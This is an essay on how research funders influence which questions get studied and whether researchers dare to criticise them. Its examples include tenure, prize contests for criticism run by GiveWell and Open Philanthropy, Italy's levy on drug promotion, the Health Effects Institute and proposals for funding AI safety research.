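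Age could also hide a benefit of tenure. In an interview with Social Science Space, Clark says that older scholars censor themselves more, probably because their views differ more from those they think colleagues want to hear. Tenured professors are generally older, so if age makes people more cautious and tenure makes them bolder, the two effects could cancel out.

A better test would follow researchers who study a sponsor's products and count their unfavourable findings before and after tenure. It should also include colleagues of the same age on soft money, because people may become more outspoken with age. Some researchers evidently value the security, since two of the scientists Kempner surveyed had moved to jobs with guaranteed salaries. None of these studies shows that such a move makes anyone more critical of a funder.

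### Who gets tenure

Tenure makes it safer for researchers to offend reviewers and funders, but they get it only after years of pleasing them. An essay in Undark (2025) describes the requirements for tenure as a series of rumours, one of which is that winning outside money can tip the decision. If the rumour is right, a university may deny tenure to people who would have used it to criticise a funder.

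Suppose that 30 of 100 new lecturers are inclined to criticise funders. If 10 of those 30 get tenure, compared with 40 of the other 70, the share of critics falls from 30 percent of the lecturers to 20 percent of the tenured professors. Tenure could still increase the amount of criticism if all 10 now speak freely and most of the original 30 would otherwise have kept quiet, but it doesn't protect the 20 critics who left without getting it.

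Clark describes a similar process among scholars whose views clash with their peers'. Some keep silent, which makes academia unpleasant for them, and others leave, so those who remain increasingly agree. Those who stay may also come to like the topics they first chose for safety. This fits the finding that nearly everyone continues some of their pre-tenure work, although people also continue work because they are good at it.

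The AAUP holds that researchers on probation should have the same academic freedom as everyone else. This is right in principle but hard to enforce, because a committee that denies someone tenure can usually find a respectable reason in their publications or teaching. A shorter probation would reduce the pressure to self-censor, but it would also give universities less evidence about the people they hire for life.

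### Secure posts in AI safety

Many AI safety researchers have nothing like tenure. Some work for nonprofits on short grants, and others for the companies whose systems they study. A company could promise not to dismiss a safety researcher, but it would still control their access to its models and what they may publish about those models. A researcher paid partly in shares would also lose money when their findings hurt the company.

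Nonprofits are easier to help, because a donor can guarantee salaries for longer. The following table assumes a researcher who costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, and a donor who takes offence at the end of the fourth year. Under the rolling contract, the donor extends the guarantee by a year annually, so each year begins with five years guaranteed. The endowment pays out 4 percent a year.

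| Arrangement | Donor's initial commitment | Guaranteed pay after the donor takes offence |
|---|---|---|
| One-year grant, renewed annually | $250,000 | None |
| Fixed five-year contract | $1.25 million | 1 year |
| Rolling five-year contract | $1.25 million | 4 years |
| Endowed post | $6.25 million | Permanent |

The rolling contract looks like the best value. It costs no more per year than the others while the donor is satisfied, and it spares the researcher the nervous final year of a fixed contract. A displeased donor can still decline to add a year, but the researcher then has four years to find other support. Five-year contracts for 100 researchers would initially commit $125 million, less than an eighth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026.

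Existing schemes vary widely in cost. The Canada Research Chairs programme gives universities C$200,000 a year for seven years for each senior chair. In 2024 the Howard Hughes Medical Institute offered its new investigators about $11 million each over seven years, which covers their salary and much of their laboratory's work. An AI safety researcher who needs a team and a lot of computing power would need funding closer to the Howard Hughes amount. If a donor guarantees only the researcher's own salary, the researcher can still worry about the team's salaries.

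Donors have good reasons to hesitate over long contracts, which also protect people who turn out to be mediocre and can outlast a promising line of AI research, since it may be obsolete within a year. Paying a person rather than a project helps with obsolescence, because the researcher can change topic. But someone who expects AI to transform the world within a few years will see little point in a thirty-year post or the seven-year probation before it.

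At a university, the donor is not the employer, but working there does not guarantee a permanent job. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Cremer had worked, was part of Oxford's philosophy faculty. Although the institute had generous donors, by its own account the faculty froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020 and later decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed in April 2024.

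A tenured professor of computer science is much safer, because the university would go on paying their salary if they criticised Anthropic. But one who specialises in testing Anthropic's models would still have something to lose, since the company could end their access and their students might hope to work there.

Donors could make secure posts more useful by paying for the protections Olivieri lacked. A contract could oblige the employer to defend a researcher against legal threats over honest findings, set aside money for lawyers, and let an independent arbitrator decide disputes about dismissal or removal from a project. This would cost little in most years. It would matter most to evaluators, because they sign confidentiality agreements with the companies they assess and may have to decide quickly whether an agreement covers a danger they have found.

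## Funders who pay for criticism of their own views

Secure jobs make critics harder to punish. A funder can also pay people to criticise it. Four contests connected with effective altruism were intended to do this in 2022 and 2023.

### Four contests

GiveWell recommends charities to donors and publishes the spreadsheets in which it estimates how much good each programme does per dollar. Its *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses* (2022) invited the public to find faults in those estimates. *Announcing a contest* (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022) asked for criticism of anything in effective altruism, from a single factual claim to the movement's moral foundations. That contest's prize money came from the Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed.

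That September the Future Fund offered much larger prizes to anyone who could change its views on AI. FTX went bankrupt in November, before the contest deadline. Nick Beckstead, who had announced the prizes and then resigned from the fund, wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay them. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) presented their smaller contest as the successor to the Future Fund's in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

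| Contest | Prize money | Judges | Entries | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's Change Our Mind Contest (2022) | $99,500 | GiveWell | 49 | Two won $20,000, eight won $5,000 and 39 won $500 |
| Effective altruism criticism contest (2022) | $120,000 | A panel drawn mostly from the movement | 341 | 31, with top prizes of $20,000 and $25,000 |
| Future Fund's AI prize (2022) | $15,000 to $1.5 million per prize | The fund, with a panel of forecasters as a check | Ended early | None |
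| Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest (2023) | $225,000 | An anonymous panel of its staff | 135 | Six, with prizes of $25,000 to $50,000 |

GiveWell gave the most specific account of what changed. It expected an entry by Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present to alter its estimate for a water chlorination programme by very roughly 5 to 10 percent. Another winner, Noah Haber, argued that a funder who picks the programmes with the highest estimates will favour those with the least certain estimates, because some of them look good only by luck. GiveWell had known about this problem but had never fully addressed it. The EA Forum's *GiveWell Change Our Mind Contest* page lists a later plan for handling uncertainty among its related posts. But GiveWell did not expect the entries to change which charities it recommended.

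The largest change that GiveWell quantified came from criticism it had not asked for. In July 2022, before the contest, three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute argued that GiveWell should assume the long-term benefits of deworming children shrink over time rather than stay constant. GiveWell expected the correction to lower its estimate of deworming's cost-effectiveness by 10 to 30 percent, and thought it would have affected $2 million to $8 million in funding. It later gave the institute $20,000 and said the critique had helped to inspire the contest.

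Open Philanthropy's contest produced no comparable figure. Open Philanthropy asked entrants how likely it was that AI able to do nearly all economically valuable work would arrive by 2043, and how likely such AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by escaping human control. The judges' own estimates on the second question ranged from about 5 to 50 percent. The winners listed in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) were mostly sceptical of the danger. One winner, for example, argued that deceptive AI was less than 1 percent likely by default. When a reader asked how much the entries had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft replied that they had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton".

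Open Philanthropy went on to spend much more on AI safety, so the sceptics evidently did not persuade it to cut back, although they may have influenced the judges. Publishing each judge's estimates from before and after reading the winning essays would have let outsiders distinguish a judge who went from 50 to 30 percent from one who did not change their estimate. The judges rewarded some essays for clearly stating an argument they rejected, so winning did not imply agreement.

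Later prizes have been smaller or have had a different target. Austin (2026), in *Manifund Essay Prize*, offered three prizes of $500 plus a bonus, one of them for essays on how to manage the large sums expected from AI companies. Astera's undated *Program Update* describes cash awards for scientists who published signed critiques of how their fields work. Nearly 200 scientists took part, so many are evidently willing to sign criticism, but they were not criticising Astera.

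### The case for paying critics

Vaintrob and colleagues argued that the world has too little good criticism because producing it is often thankless. Someone who spends a month checking another person's calculations gets little credit, especially if they turn out to be right. Charities also lack the warning a business gets from losing money, since they can keep raising funds for programmes that do not work. The organisers were willing to reward entrants who checked a claim and confirmed it, and to consider paying in advance for large projects that entrants could not otherwise afford.

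A contest can also encourage criticism from people who would never enter it. If a funder publicly gives $50,000 to someone who says its strategy is wrong, its grantees have some reason to think that they can criticize it too. This could help where researchers fear a reaction that would never come, as may have happened in the dispute over "Democratising Risk".

The contests turned up new ideas. GiveWell counted 100 separate suggestions in its 49 entries and set up a system to track its response to each. A judge in the effective altruism contest who read 170 entries found dozens of new points, although most entries repeated old ones.

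### What a critic stands to lose

Suppose a researcher has a 5 percent chance of winning $50,000 for an essay that attacks a funder's strategy, which is worth $2,500 on average. If the researcher also hopes to renew a $300,000 grant from the same funder, and thinks the essay would make losing it 2 percentage points more likely, the expected loss is $6,000. The grantee would lose $3,500 on average by entering, while someone with no grant to lose would gain $2,500. Outsiders will therefore enter the contest, but many of the people who know the funder best will not.

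The real contests paid less than this. The prize money came to about $2,000 per entry at GiveWell, $1,700 at Open Philanthropy and $350 in the effective altruism contest, without subtracting anything for the time spent writing. The table shows how different rules would change the invented grantee's decision.

| Situation | Expected prize | Expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grant to lose | $2,500 | $0 | +$2,500 |
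| Grantee signs the essay | $2,500 | $6,000 | −$3,500 |
| Grantee is anonymous, with a 25% chance that the funder identifies them | $2,500 | $1,500 | +$1,000 |
| Outside judges raise the chance of winning to 8% | $4,000 | $6,000 | −$2,000 |
| Funder has guaranteed the renewal | $2,500 | $0 | +$2,500 |
| Grantee fears only a 0.5-point rise in the risk | $2,500 | $1,500 | +$1,000 |

Anonymity helps the grantee as long as the funder's chance of working out who wrote the essay is below about 42 percent. In a field as small as AI safety, the chance could easily be higher, because only a few people may know the facts that make the essay worth reading. The effective altruism contest accepted anonymous entries, and two of the three runners-up that evaluated a named organisation's work came from authors who withheld their names. Open Philanthropy promised blind grading only for the first screening,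 and it encouraged entrants to post their essays publicly.

Outside judges do not protect the grantee, because the funder can still read the essay. They help only if they are more likely to reward an unwelcome argument, and they would have to raise the chance of winning to 12 percent for the grantee to break even. A guaranteed renewal removes the loss for as long as the guarantee lasts.

The last row of the table gives the best argument for holding contests. If a contest persuades grantees that the risk is half a point instead of two, it reduces their expected loss by $4,500, which is more than the prize is worth to them. It's unclear whether contests do persuade grantees. When a reader asked the organisers of the effective altruism contest how they would prevent a backlash against critics, Moorhouse replied that the best plan would depend on the case, and offered to pass on criticism privately.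 The answer was honest, but a worried grantee might have wanted a promise that there would be no backlash.

Open Philanthropy's treatment of one grantee was more reassuring. In December 2022 it recommended grants of $6.3 million to the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute then published forecasting tournament results that Open Philanthropy called the best recent challenge to its views on AI, and received a separate $75,000 award for them. This grantee was rewarded for contradicting the funder's forecasts, but it may be riskier for a grantee to accuse a funder's staff of favouring their friends.

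### Who sets the question and picks the judges

The Future Fund defined precisely what would count as changing its mind. Beckstead put the chance that humanity would lose control of advanced AI, with catastrophic results, at 15 percent if such AI arrived by 2070. Anyone whose published analysis moved that figure down to 7 percent or up to 35 percent would win $500,000, or $1.5 million for moving it below 3 percent or above 75 percent. The probability estimates were Beckstead's own, not necessarily those of the fund's other staff or its donors.

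The precision made the task clear to critics but excluded a lot of criticism. Commenters pointed out that someone could accept Beckstead's 15 percent and still think the fund was wasting its money, perhaps because grants could not reduce the risk or because another danger was more urgent. That argument would not qualify for the largest prizes. The fund also did not plan to read every entry and would rely partly on people it trusted to point out the good ones, which put unknown critics at a disadvantage.

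Beckstead acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit the spending was a mistake. The fund therefore planned to have a panel of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, review some entries and award prizes the fund had wrongly withheld. But the panel's guaranteed alternative prize was only $200,000, compared with $500,000 to $1.5 million for the fund's own prize.

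Open Philanthropy had no such check. The philosopher David Thorstad urged it to use outside judges, since groups of like-minded people tend to reinforce each other's views. He said a foundation would ordinarily put no more than one or two of its own people on a prize panel and fill the rest with leading specialists. Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink and expected most entries to come from people who shared much of the staff's outlook. But he argued that the prize was meant to change Open Philanthropy's thinking, which an outsider would find harder to represent.

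Outsiders are better placed to judge whether an argument is good, but only the funder can report whether it was persuaded. A funder that offers prizes for criticism of its views could let outsiders choose the winners, then publish a reply to each, including what it would do differently. If it rejected an argument that every outside judge admired, readers could at least see its reasons.

### Small corrections and basic challenges

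In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, Mowshowitz (2022) praised the organisers of the effective altruism contest for offering money but argued that they were inviting superficial criticism. Their announcement said that the most useful entries would recommend some "specific, realistic action or change of belief". Someone who thinks a movement should stop what it is doing may have no such improvement to suggest. Mowshowitz listed 21 assumptions that the contest mostly took for granted, beginning with utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. The judges were insiders who probably shared those assumptions. Effective altruists could then congratulate themselves on seeking criticism without hearing the kind that mattered. Mowshowitz wanted the judges to consider only whether an entry had changed their minds about something important.

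The organisers had denied in advance that the contest was meant to make the movement look open-minded. Moorhouse defended the choice of judges by arguing that it showed the large organisations were taking part in earnest, and that people who knew the movement well could best recognise a neglected criticism. Judges would also withdraw from any case where a conflict of interest might prevent a fair evaluation.

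Scott Alexander argued almost the opposite of Mowshowitz in *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). Alexander, a psychiatrist, observed that colleagues will cheerfully agree that their whole profession is racist, but get angry if someone asks why they prescribe one form of ketamine rather than another. They can accept the general charge because it accuses nobody in particular and requires little of them, but the question about ketamine implies that they are failing their own patients. Alexander's example from effective altruism was a review by Nuño Sempere, which argued that Open Philanthropy's grants for criminal justice reform had done less good than its other programmes. The review led to a real argument, including over whether it was too hostile to identifiable people.

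Alexander also thought that fundamental change usually starts with small errors that pile up, as when astronomers found that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. This is a good reason to pay for corrections, but they lead to fundamental change only if somebody eventually asks what the errors have in common, and a funder that fixes each one separately may never ask. People who make sweeping criticisms also come under pressure to be specific. In a reply featured on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), Mowshowitz said that a shorter complaint on Twitter had mainly prompted people to ask what exactly was wrong.

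The contest results do not clearly favour either of them. The largest award, $25,000, went to Alex Bates for two submissions on GiveWell's model and its treatment of uncertainty. But one of the $20,000 prizes went to Lukas Gloor's attempt to rethink the ethics of creating new people, which questioned an assumption behind much of the movement's moral reasoning. Sempere's review won $5,000, although Open Philanthropy's chief of staff was on the panel. Many of the judges disagreed with Mowshowitz's own essay, but it still won $1,000.

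Whether a criticism threatens the person paying for it probably matters more to a funder's critics than how sweeping it is. One entry argued that effective altruism had a conflict of interest because it depended on the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, whose money was also paying for the prizes. It won nothing, though one judge later recommended reading it. When the organisers announced the winners, weeks before FTX collapsed, a reader asked why nobody had examined where Bankman-Fried's wealth came from.

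This does not show that the judges were protecting their donor. The entry complained of conflicts of interest, not fraud, and the judge who recommended it did not accept all of its claims. Still, there were 341 entries, and none of the published awards went to an essay mainly about FTX, whose failure soon harmed the movement more than any error in GiveWell's spreadsheets. Anyone who cites such a contest as proof of openness should be able to say what it revealed about its funders.

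### Opponents on the payroll

A funder can also arrange for criticism all year round. The best evidence that this changes grants comes from GiveWell, whose staff spent part of 2023 "red teaming" its four top charities, or looking for ways the case for them could be wrong. They found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. According to GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, the red teaming led to about $37 million in grants that GiveWell would not otherwise have made in 2024 and prevented about $20 million, out of about $340 million in total. The main cause was a decision to use several sources of data on the burden of disease.

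These are GiveWell's own rough estimates, but they are several times larger than the sums affected by the deworming critique. Staff can see unpublished work and keep pressing for a change after pointing out a mistake. However, the staff changed how GiveWell applied its method and left in place the method itself and the decision to concentrate on global health. An employee who thought GiveWell should not exist would risk even more by saying so than a grantee, whose salary may come from several funders.

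GiveWell has since used AI to look for weaknesses in its own work, an experiment described in *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2026), and invited the public to try their own methods on its reports. An AI model does not depend on grant renewals, so it has no financial reason to flatter the funder. But GiveWell still writes the instructions and decides which objections to take seriously, and a model that reads only published reports has no access to what grantees withhold.

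Outside reviewers are more independent, but the funder can disagree with them. Before the Future Fund announced its prize, several academics had reviewed an Open Philanthropy report on whether AI could make the world economy grow explosively. One commenter on the prize quoted two economists who thought such growth very unlikely. Dietrich Vollrath put the probability at about zero, and Ben Jones doubted that growth would reach 30 percent a year by 2100. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, nevertheless wrote that his view of AI's importance had survived all the scrutiny and that he now held it more strongly.

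The report's author replied that the reviewers had also praised it, and that their reviews made it less likely the funder had missed something important. That is a fair defence, especially as Jones presented his doubts partly as intuition. A funder that always deferred to reviewers could be as wrong as one that never did. But the commenter was right to ask the Future Fund why experts would spend months on an essay without knowing why earlier criticism had failed to change anyone's mind.

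In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work out in advance which beliefs divide them and what evidence would settle the matter. In 2023 Schukraft was taking part in one with people who disagreed with Open Philanthropy about AI risk, hoping to agree on how new developments should change each side's estimates. Critics could then check whether the funder changed its estimates as agreed when the evidence arrived. But for the agreement to affect its strategy, the funder would also have to say beforehand which grants would depend on those estimates.

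Grantees can report what it is like to depend on the funder, which reviewers and opponents cannot. An anonymous survey would let them do so, provided that somebody else collects the answers and passes on only the results for groups large enough to hide individuals. If a funder supports ten evaluators, a complaint about its evaluation grants could have come from only ten people, and a cautious grantee will leave the box blank. The survey would also need to reach rejected applicants and people who decided not to apply. Unless the funder publishes both the complaints and the decisions they altered, as GiveWell did with its mistakes, nobody outside can tell whether the survey changed the funder's strategy.

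## Giving the choice of questions to someone other than the funder

Secure posts and criticism prizes leave the funder free to decide what it pays for. The packaging company could give its chemists ten-year contracts, offer a prize for the best attack on its strategy, and still fund only work on sorting. Some research programmes take the choice of questions away from the people whose money they spend. The Italian medicines agency, AIFA, uses a levy on drug promotion to pay for trials that companies have little reason to run. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) has two sponsors with opposed interests. The James Lind Alliance, a British initiative, brings patients, carers and clinicians together to rank unanswered questions.

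| | AIFA's programme | Health Effects Institute | James Lind Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Drug companies, by law | The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers, half each | The organisations behind each ranking pay for it, and any funder may pay for the research |
| Who picks topics | The agency | The institute, after advice from sponsors and others | Patients, carers and clinicians |
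| Who picks researchers | A committee the agency appoints, then its board | A committee without core sponsors | Whoever funds the research |
| Who can stop the money | The agency or the Italian government | Either sponsor | Any funder, by ignoring the ranking |

### Italy's levy on drug promotion

Drug companies in Italy must pay 5 percent of their yearly spending on promotion into a national fund. Since 2005 AIFA, the Italian medicines agency, has used part of the fund for research in areas of limited commercial interest (Traversa, Masiero and colleagues, 2016, *Italian program for independent research on drugs*). The first three calls for proposals funded 151 studies with about €78 million (Bonini, 2010, *Feasibility and challenges of independent research on drugs*).

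In January 2025 the board of AIFA set aside €20 million for a call under the programme, covering 13 lines of research in two areas, antibiotic-resistant infections and precision medicine (fitting treatment to the individual patient) (AIFA, 2025). Only non-profit institutions could apply, and the lead investigator could have no financial ties to the maker of the drug under test. An expert committee scores the proposals, and the board approves the final ranking. The agency can cancel a grant for breaches such as missing deadlines or failing to send reports, but the listed grounds do not include an unwelcome result. Coca-Cola, by contrast, could end its South Carolina agreement without giving any reason.

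The companies have no say at any stage of the programme, so they cannot influence which questions are studied. They also owe the levy whatever the studies find, so a researcher who depends on these grants has less to fear from them and less reason to self-censor, though the researcher may still want to please the agency.

Traversa and colleagues followed 62 projects on rare diseases from the first three calls, 39 of which had led to a publication by November 2015. One trial compared two versions of a clotting factor for severe haemophilia, one made from donated plasma and one genetically engineered. Patients on the engineered version developed treatment-blocking antibodies at nearly twice the rate of patients on the plasma version. The plasma version also costs at least 30 percent less, and Traversa and colleagues calculate that switching to it could save the Italian health service more in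 one year than all 62 studies cost.

Makers of the engineered version had no reason to want that comparison, but makers of the plasma version did and might eventually have paid for it. Traversa and colleagues think companies would have run few of the 62 studies, though they did not compare the studies' topics with those of company trials.

Companies now study rare diseases too. *Rare disease clinical trials in Italy (2022–May 2026)* (De Paola, Galliccia and colleagues, 2026), written by AIFA staff, reports that 969 of 3,299 applications to run drug trials in Italy were for rare diseases, and that commercial sponsors submitted the vast majority of those. If the programme funds research that companies would not, that research probably differs in the kind of question, such as whether a cheaper treatment works better, rather than in the disease studied.

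The agency also excludes some questions. The 2025 call accepts only drug trials, so it excludes neglected treatments such as exercise for depression. The 2016 call ruled out systematic reviews of existing evidence and gave no reason, according to *Can systematic reviews contribute to regulatory decisions?* (2017).

The levy also guarantees income without guaranteeing that it will be spent on research. AIFA dropped its rare-disease calls after three years, and in 2016 the whole programme was on hold. Traversa and colleagues suspect that officials were sceptical of independent research and impatient for results. The calls later resumed, and in June 2026 AIFA (2026) approved 19 rare-disease projects worth €17.6 million, this time with money from a 2021 law on rare diseases. The first eight judges on the list AIFA (2025) published for that call were its own staff, so the firewall that keeps companies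 out still lets the agency help choose the researchers.

### Two sponsors with opposed interests

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) grew out of a dispute between the EPA and American vehicle makers. A 1977 law required the manufacturers to test the health effects of their vehicles' emissions, which led to what Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, calls "dueling, defensive science". The two sides set up HEI together in 1980. The EPA gave it $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to the agency's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019), which implies about $50 million in core funding from the two sponsors combined.

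The sponsors approve HEI's board and advise on topics, but they have no part in choosing the teams. Every five years, when HEI draws up a new plan, they decide whether to renew their funding.

This arrangement suits questions the sponsors disagree about. In the 1990s Harvard researchers linked fine particles in the air to early deaths, and industry critics demanded to see the data. The EPA, industry and Congress called for a new analysis. HEI's team, which had access to all the data, largely confirmed the original findings in 2000, and neither sponsor could easily dismiss the result as the other's propaganda.

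A question that might embarrass both sponsors is less likely to get their support. If the official emissions test badly understated what cars emit on the road, for example, the carmakers would benefit from the lenient test and the agency would be responsible for it. Outsiders could still suggest the topic for the five-year plan. Joint funding weakens each sponsor's own control of the agenda but doesn't remove the control they share. It also reduces self-censorship among HEI's researchers, since neither sponsor can deny them the next grant, but the institute's managers still need both sponsors to renew its funding.

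That dependence has become riskier. In 2025 the EPA cancelled research grants, including one to study how heat and air pollution affect children's health in New York State. An EPA spokesperson told The 19th (2025) that the previous administration should not have forced its "radical agenda" on the agency. The EPA also ended a contract with the National Academies for a report on the combined effects of pollution and other health threats. The agency gave no public explanation, according to NYU Law's *Environmental Groups Probe EPA’s Abrupt Halt to Scientific Report on Cumulative Impacts* (2026), a press release from groups that have requested the records.

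HEI has fared better so far. HigherGov, a database of government awards, lists EPA money for HEI's 2025–2030 plan. But if the EPA withdrew, the vehicle makers would become the main sponsors, and the institute would lose the balance that made it credible.

### Questions ranked by patients and clinicians

Patients, carers, clinicians or researchers can start a James Lind Alliance partnership on a particular condition. Crowe and colleagues describe the procedure, which begins with a survey of the questions about treatment that people would like research to answer. The partnership merges similar questions and removes those that up-to-date systematic reviews have already settled. A public vote cuts the list to 30 or fewer, and workshop participants then rank the top ten, with neutral facilitators to stop the professionals from dominating.

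Crowe and colleagues compared registered trials with the priorities of 14 partnerships, all of which used this method. Drugs were much rarer in the partnerships' priorities than in commercial trials, but many things besides the ranking procedure could explain that gap. Crowe and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison, by Iain Chalmers and others, of trials that British non-commercial funders supported between 1980 and 2002. The Medical Research Council and the medical charities mostly responded to researchers' proposals, and their trials concentrated on drugs, cancer and heart disease. The health departments and National Health Service programmes mostly chose a question first and then invited proposals, and their trials covered many more treatments and conditions.

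No company chose the topics in either group, so who picks the question seems to matter even among public and charitable funders. But the funders had different missions, which may explain part of the difference.

The alliance is weak because its rankings come with no research money. Some charities have commissioned studies from the lists, but other funders can ignore them, so the alliance influences which questions get studied only where a funder cooperates. It does little about self-censorship, although a public list might make it easier for a nervous researcher to propose a sensitive study. Proposing a test of contaminants sounds less like an accusation when consumers have ranked it first.

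A funder could also influence the ranking indirectly. Redman (2023), in *Rebalancing commercial and public interests in prioritizing biomedical, social and environmental aspects*, notes that some patient groups take company money and do not disclose it when they comment on regulations. The partnership also checks questions against existing reviews. If industrial selection has filled a field with reassuring studies, a review may report that a question is settled, and the partnership will remove it.

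### Tobacco money at arm's length

The American tobacco companies' research committee, founded in 1954 and later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, also had a board of independent scientists award its grants. Many of them were for basic biology that could not settle whether cigarettes were killing people. Company lawyers ran "special projects" that bypassed the board. When Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed scientists with council grants, more than 90 percent agreed that smoking causes serious and often fatal diseases, so the money had evidently not bought their opinions. The industry still benefited, because it could point to the council as proof that it was investigating the question. The council closed under the 1998 settlement between the companies and the American states.

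In 2017 Philip Morris International pledged about $80 million a year for 12 years to the new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The foundation had its own board and rules meant to keep it independent, but its mission included research on cigarette alternatives, which the company was selling. The World Health Organization refused to work with it. In 2023 the company ended the arrangement early with a final payment of $122.5 million, and the foundation later changed its name.

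In both cases a single industry voluntarily funded the body, defined its purpose before any independent board met, and kept control of its agenda. By contrast, Italy's companies cannot withdraw, and HEI's vehicle makers have to share control with their regulator.

### Lotteries and awards without a topic

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject weak proposals and the funder chooses among the rest at random. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded its Explorer Grants this way since 2013.

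Suppose the packaging company receives 100 sound proposals, ten of them on contaminants, and can fund 20. If its managers choose, they may fund none of the ten. A lottery would fund two of the ten on average, with only about a 10 percent chance of funding none. A chemist who has annoyed the company would have the same one-in-five chance as every other applicant, which should also reduce self-censorship.

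But proposals to study contaminants have no chance in the lottery if the company's call covers only sorting, or if reviewers can reject inconvenient proposals as unsound. The lottery limits the funder's discretion only at the last step, so it works best when the call is broad and outsiders do the screening. It also gives a poor question the same chance as an excellent one once both pass screening, which is a serious drawback only if reviewers can tell them apart.

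Unrestricted awards let researchers choose the topic after they have the money. The MacArthur Foundation gives its fellows $800,000 over five years with no conditions on how they use it. Nobody can apply for the award and it can't be renewed, so a fellow has little reason to fear the foundation. For the winners, this addresses both the funder's choice of questions and self-censorship. But the funder still picks the people, and a company could practise industrial selection by giving unrestricted awards only to chemists who already prefer sorting.

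### Governments have interests too

Most of these arrangements let someone else choose the questions, often a public body with its own interests. AIFA, for example, regulates the drugs it funds research on, and might not welcome a study showing that it had missed a danger.

*How governments influence public health research* (Senior, Teimouri and colleagues, 2025) reviews documented cases of governments interfering with academic research they had funded. It found 17 documents, mostly about Britain and Australia, which described 126 forms of influence. Some were direct, such as blocking or delaying publication, and others were indirect, such as threatening the loss of a contract or making researchers afraid to report unwelcome findings. Thirteen documents reported mainly negative influence, and one reported only positive influence.

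The review cannot show how common such interference is, because people are more likely to write about bad experiences than uneventful ones. Senior and colleagues also chose to study how governments affect the conduct of research rather than the choice of topics, though some of their cases do concern topics. One study suggested that the demand for evidence to support childhood obesity policies in New South Wales may have crowded out other questions. In the same state, officials helped set priorities for research on sexually transmitted infections, which made the findings more likely to be used.

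Redman adds that American public funding already favours commercial products, partly because the law encourages universities to turn publicly funded research into products. Specialists who advise public funders also have an interest in directing money to their own disciplines.

The objection is correct that nobody neutral is available to choose the questions. But a question goes unstudied only if every funder avoids it. If three funders each have a 50 percent chance of avoiding contaminants, and they decide independently, there is a one-in-eight chance that all three will. If two of them copy the first, the chance is one in two. Moving some choices to people with different interests is therefore worthwhile even if they are no wiser than the company. If Redman is right, public and commercial choices may be less independent than they look, which would reduce the benefit.

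### The Alignment Project

The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for alignment research. The backers included the Canadian government's AI safety institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. By February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, and the total had reached £27 million. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of that, about a fifth.

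The institute sets the research agenda and selects the projects with advice from outside experts. OpenAI said its money would go through the existing selection process. So, as at HEI, the companies do not pick the grantees. The project could also survive if one of them left. But their contributions are voluntary, and the government is a less reliable counterweight than a regulator in open conflict with an industry. It wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and the institute needs their cooperation to test unreleased models. A grantee who criticises OpenAI has less to fear than one funded directly by OpenAI, but may still wonder how the institute would react.

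The project also does less to widen the range of questions than to change who chooses among alignment questions. Alignment already gets much of the field's money, and a study of whether people become dependent on companion chatbots would not obviously fit the project. The government narrowed the institute's own remit as well in February 2025, when it changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security" and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

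A levy like Italy's would give AI companies less influence over which questions get studied. If they spent $2 billion a year on promotion, a 5 percent levy would raise $100 million, nearly three times the Alignment Project's total. Legislators could divide the money among several bodies. One could use the James Lind Alliance's method to let teachers, patients and parents rank questions about products they use. The public may be poorly placed to rank technical questions about future systems, so experts would need to allocate a separate share.

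### Access without an invitation

Money alone would not be enough to answer questions that depend on company records, so Strauss and colleagues want regulated access to those records. The European Union's Digital Services Act is a partial model. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to ask a national regulator for unpublished data from the largest online platforms and search engines. The researchers propose the question, which must concern risks to society, and they must be independent of commercial interests. The platform can ask the regulator to amend a request, for example to protect trade secrets, but it does not choose the researchers.

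Giving researchers a legal right to data weakens the company's control of the agenda. It also reduces self-censorship because these researchers, unlike METR at Anthropic, do not have to hope for another invitation. But the law covers a chatbot only if it is part of a service that the European Commission has designated as a very large platform or search engine.

Researchers can also collect records without the company's help. For *WildChat* (2024), Wenting Zhao and colleagues offered people free use of ChatGPT if they agreed to share their conversations, and published a million of them. Anyone can now use that data to study their own questions. But people who know that others will read their conversations may use a chatbot differently, and are unlikely to confide in it as a lonely teenager might. A study of emotional dependence would need to follow ordinary users for months, and only the companies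 have those records.
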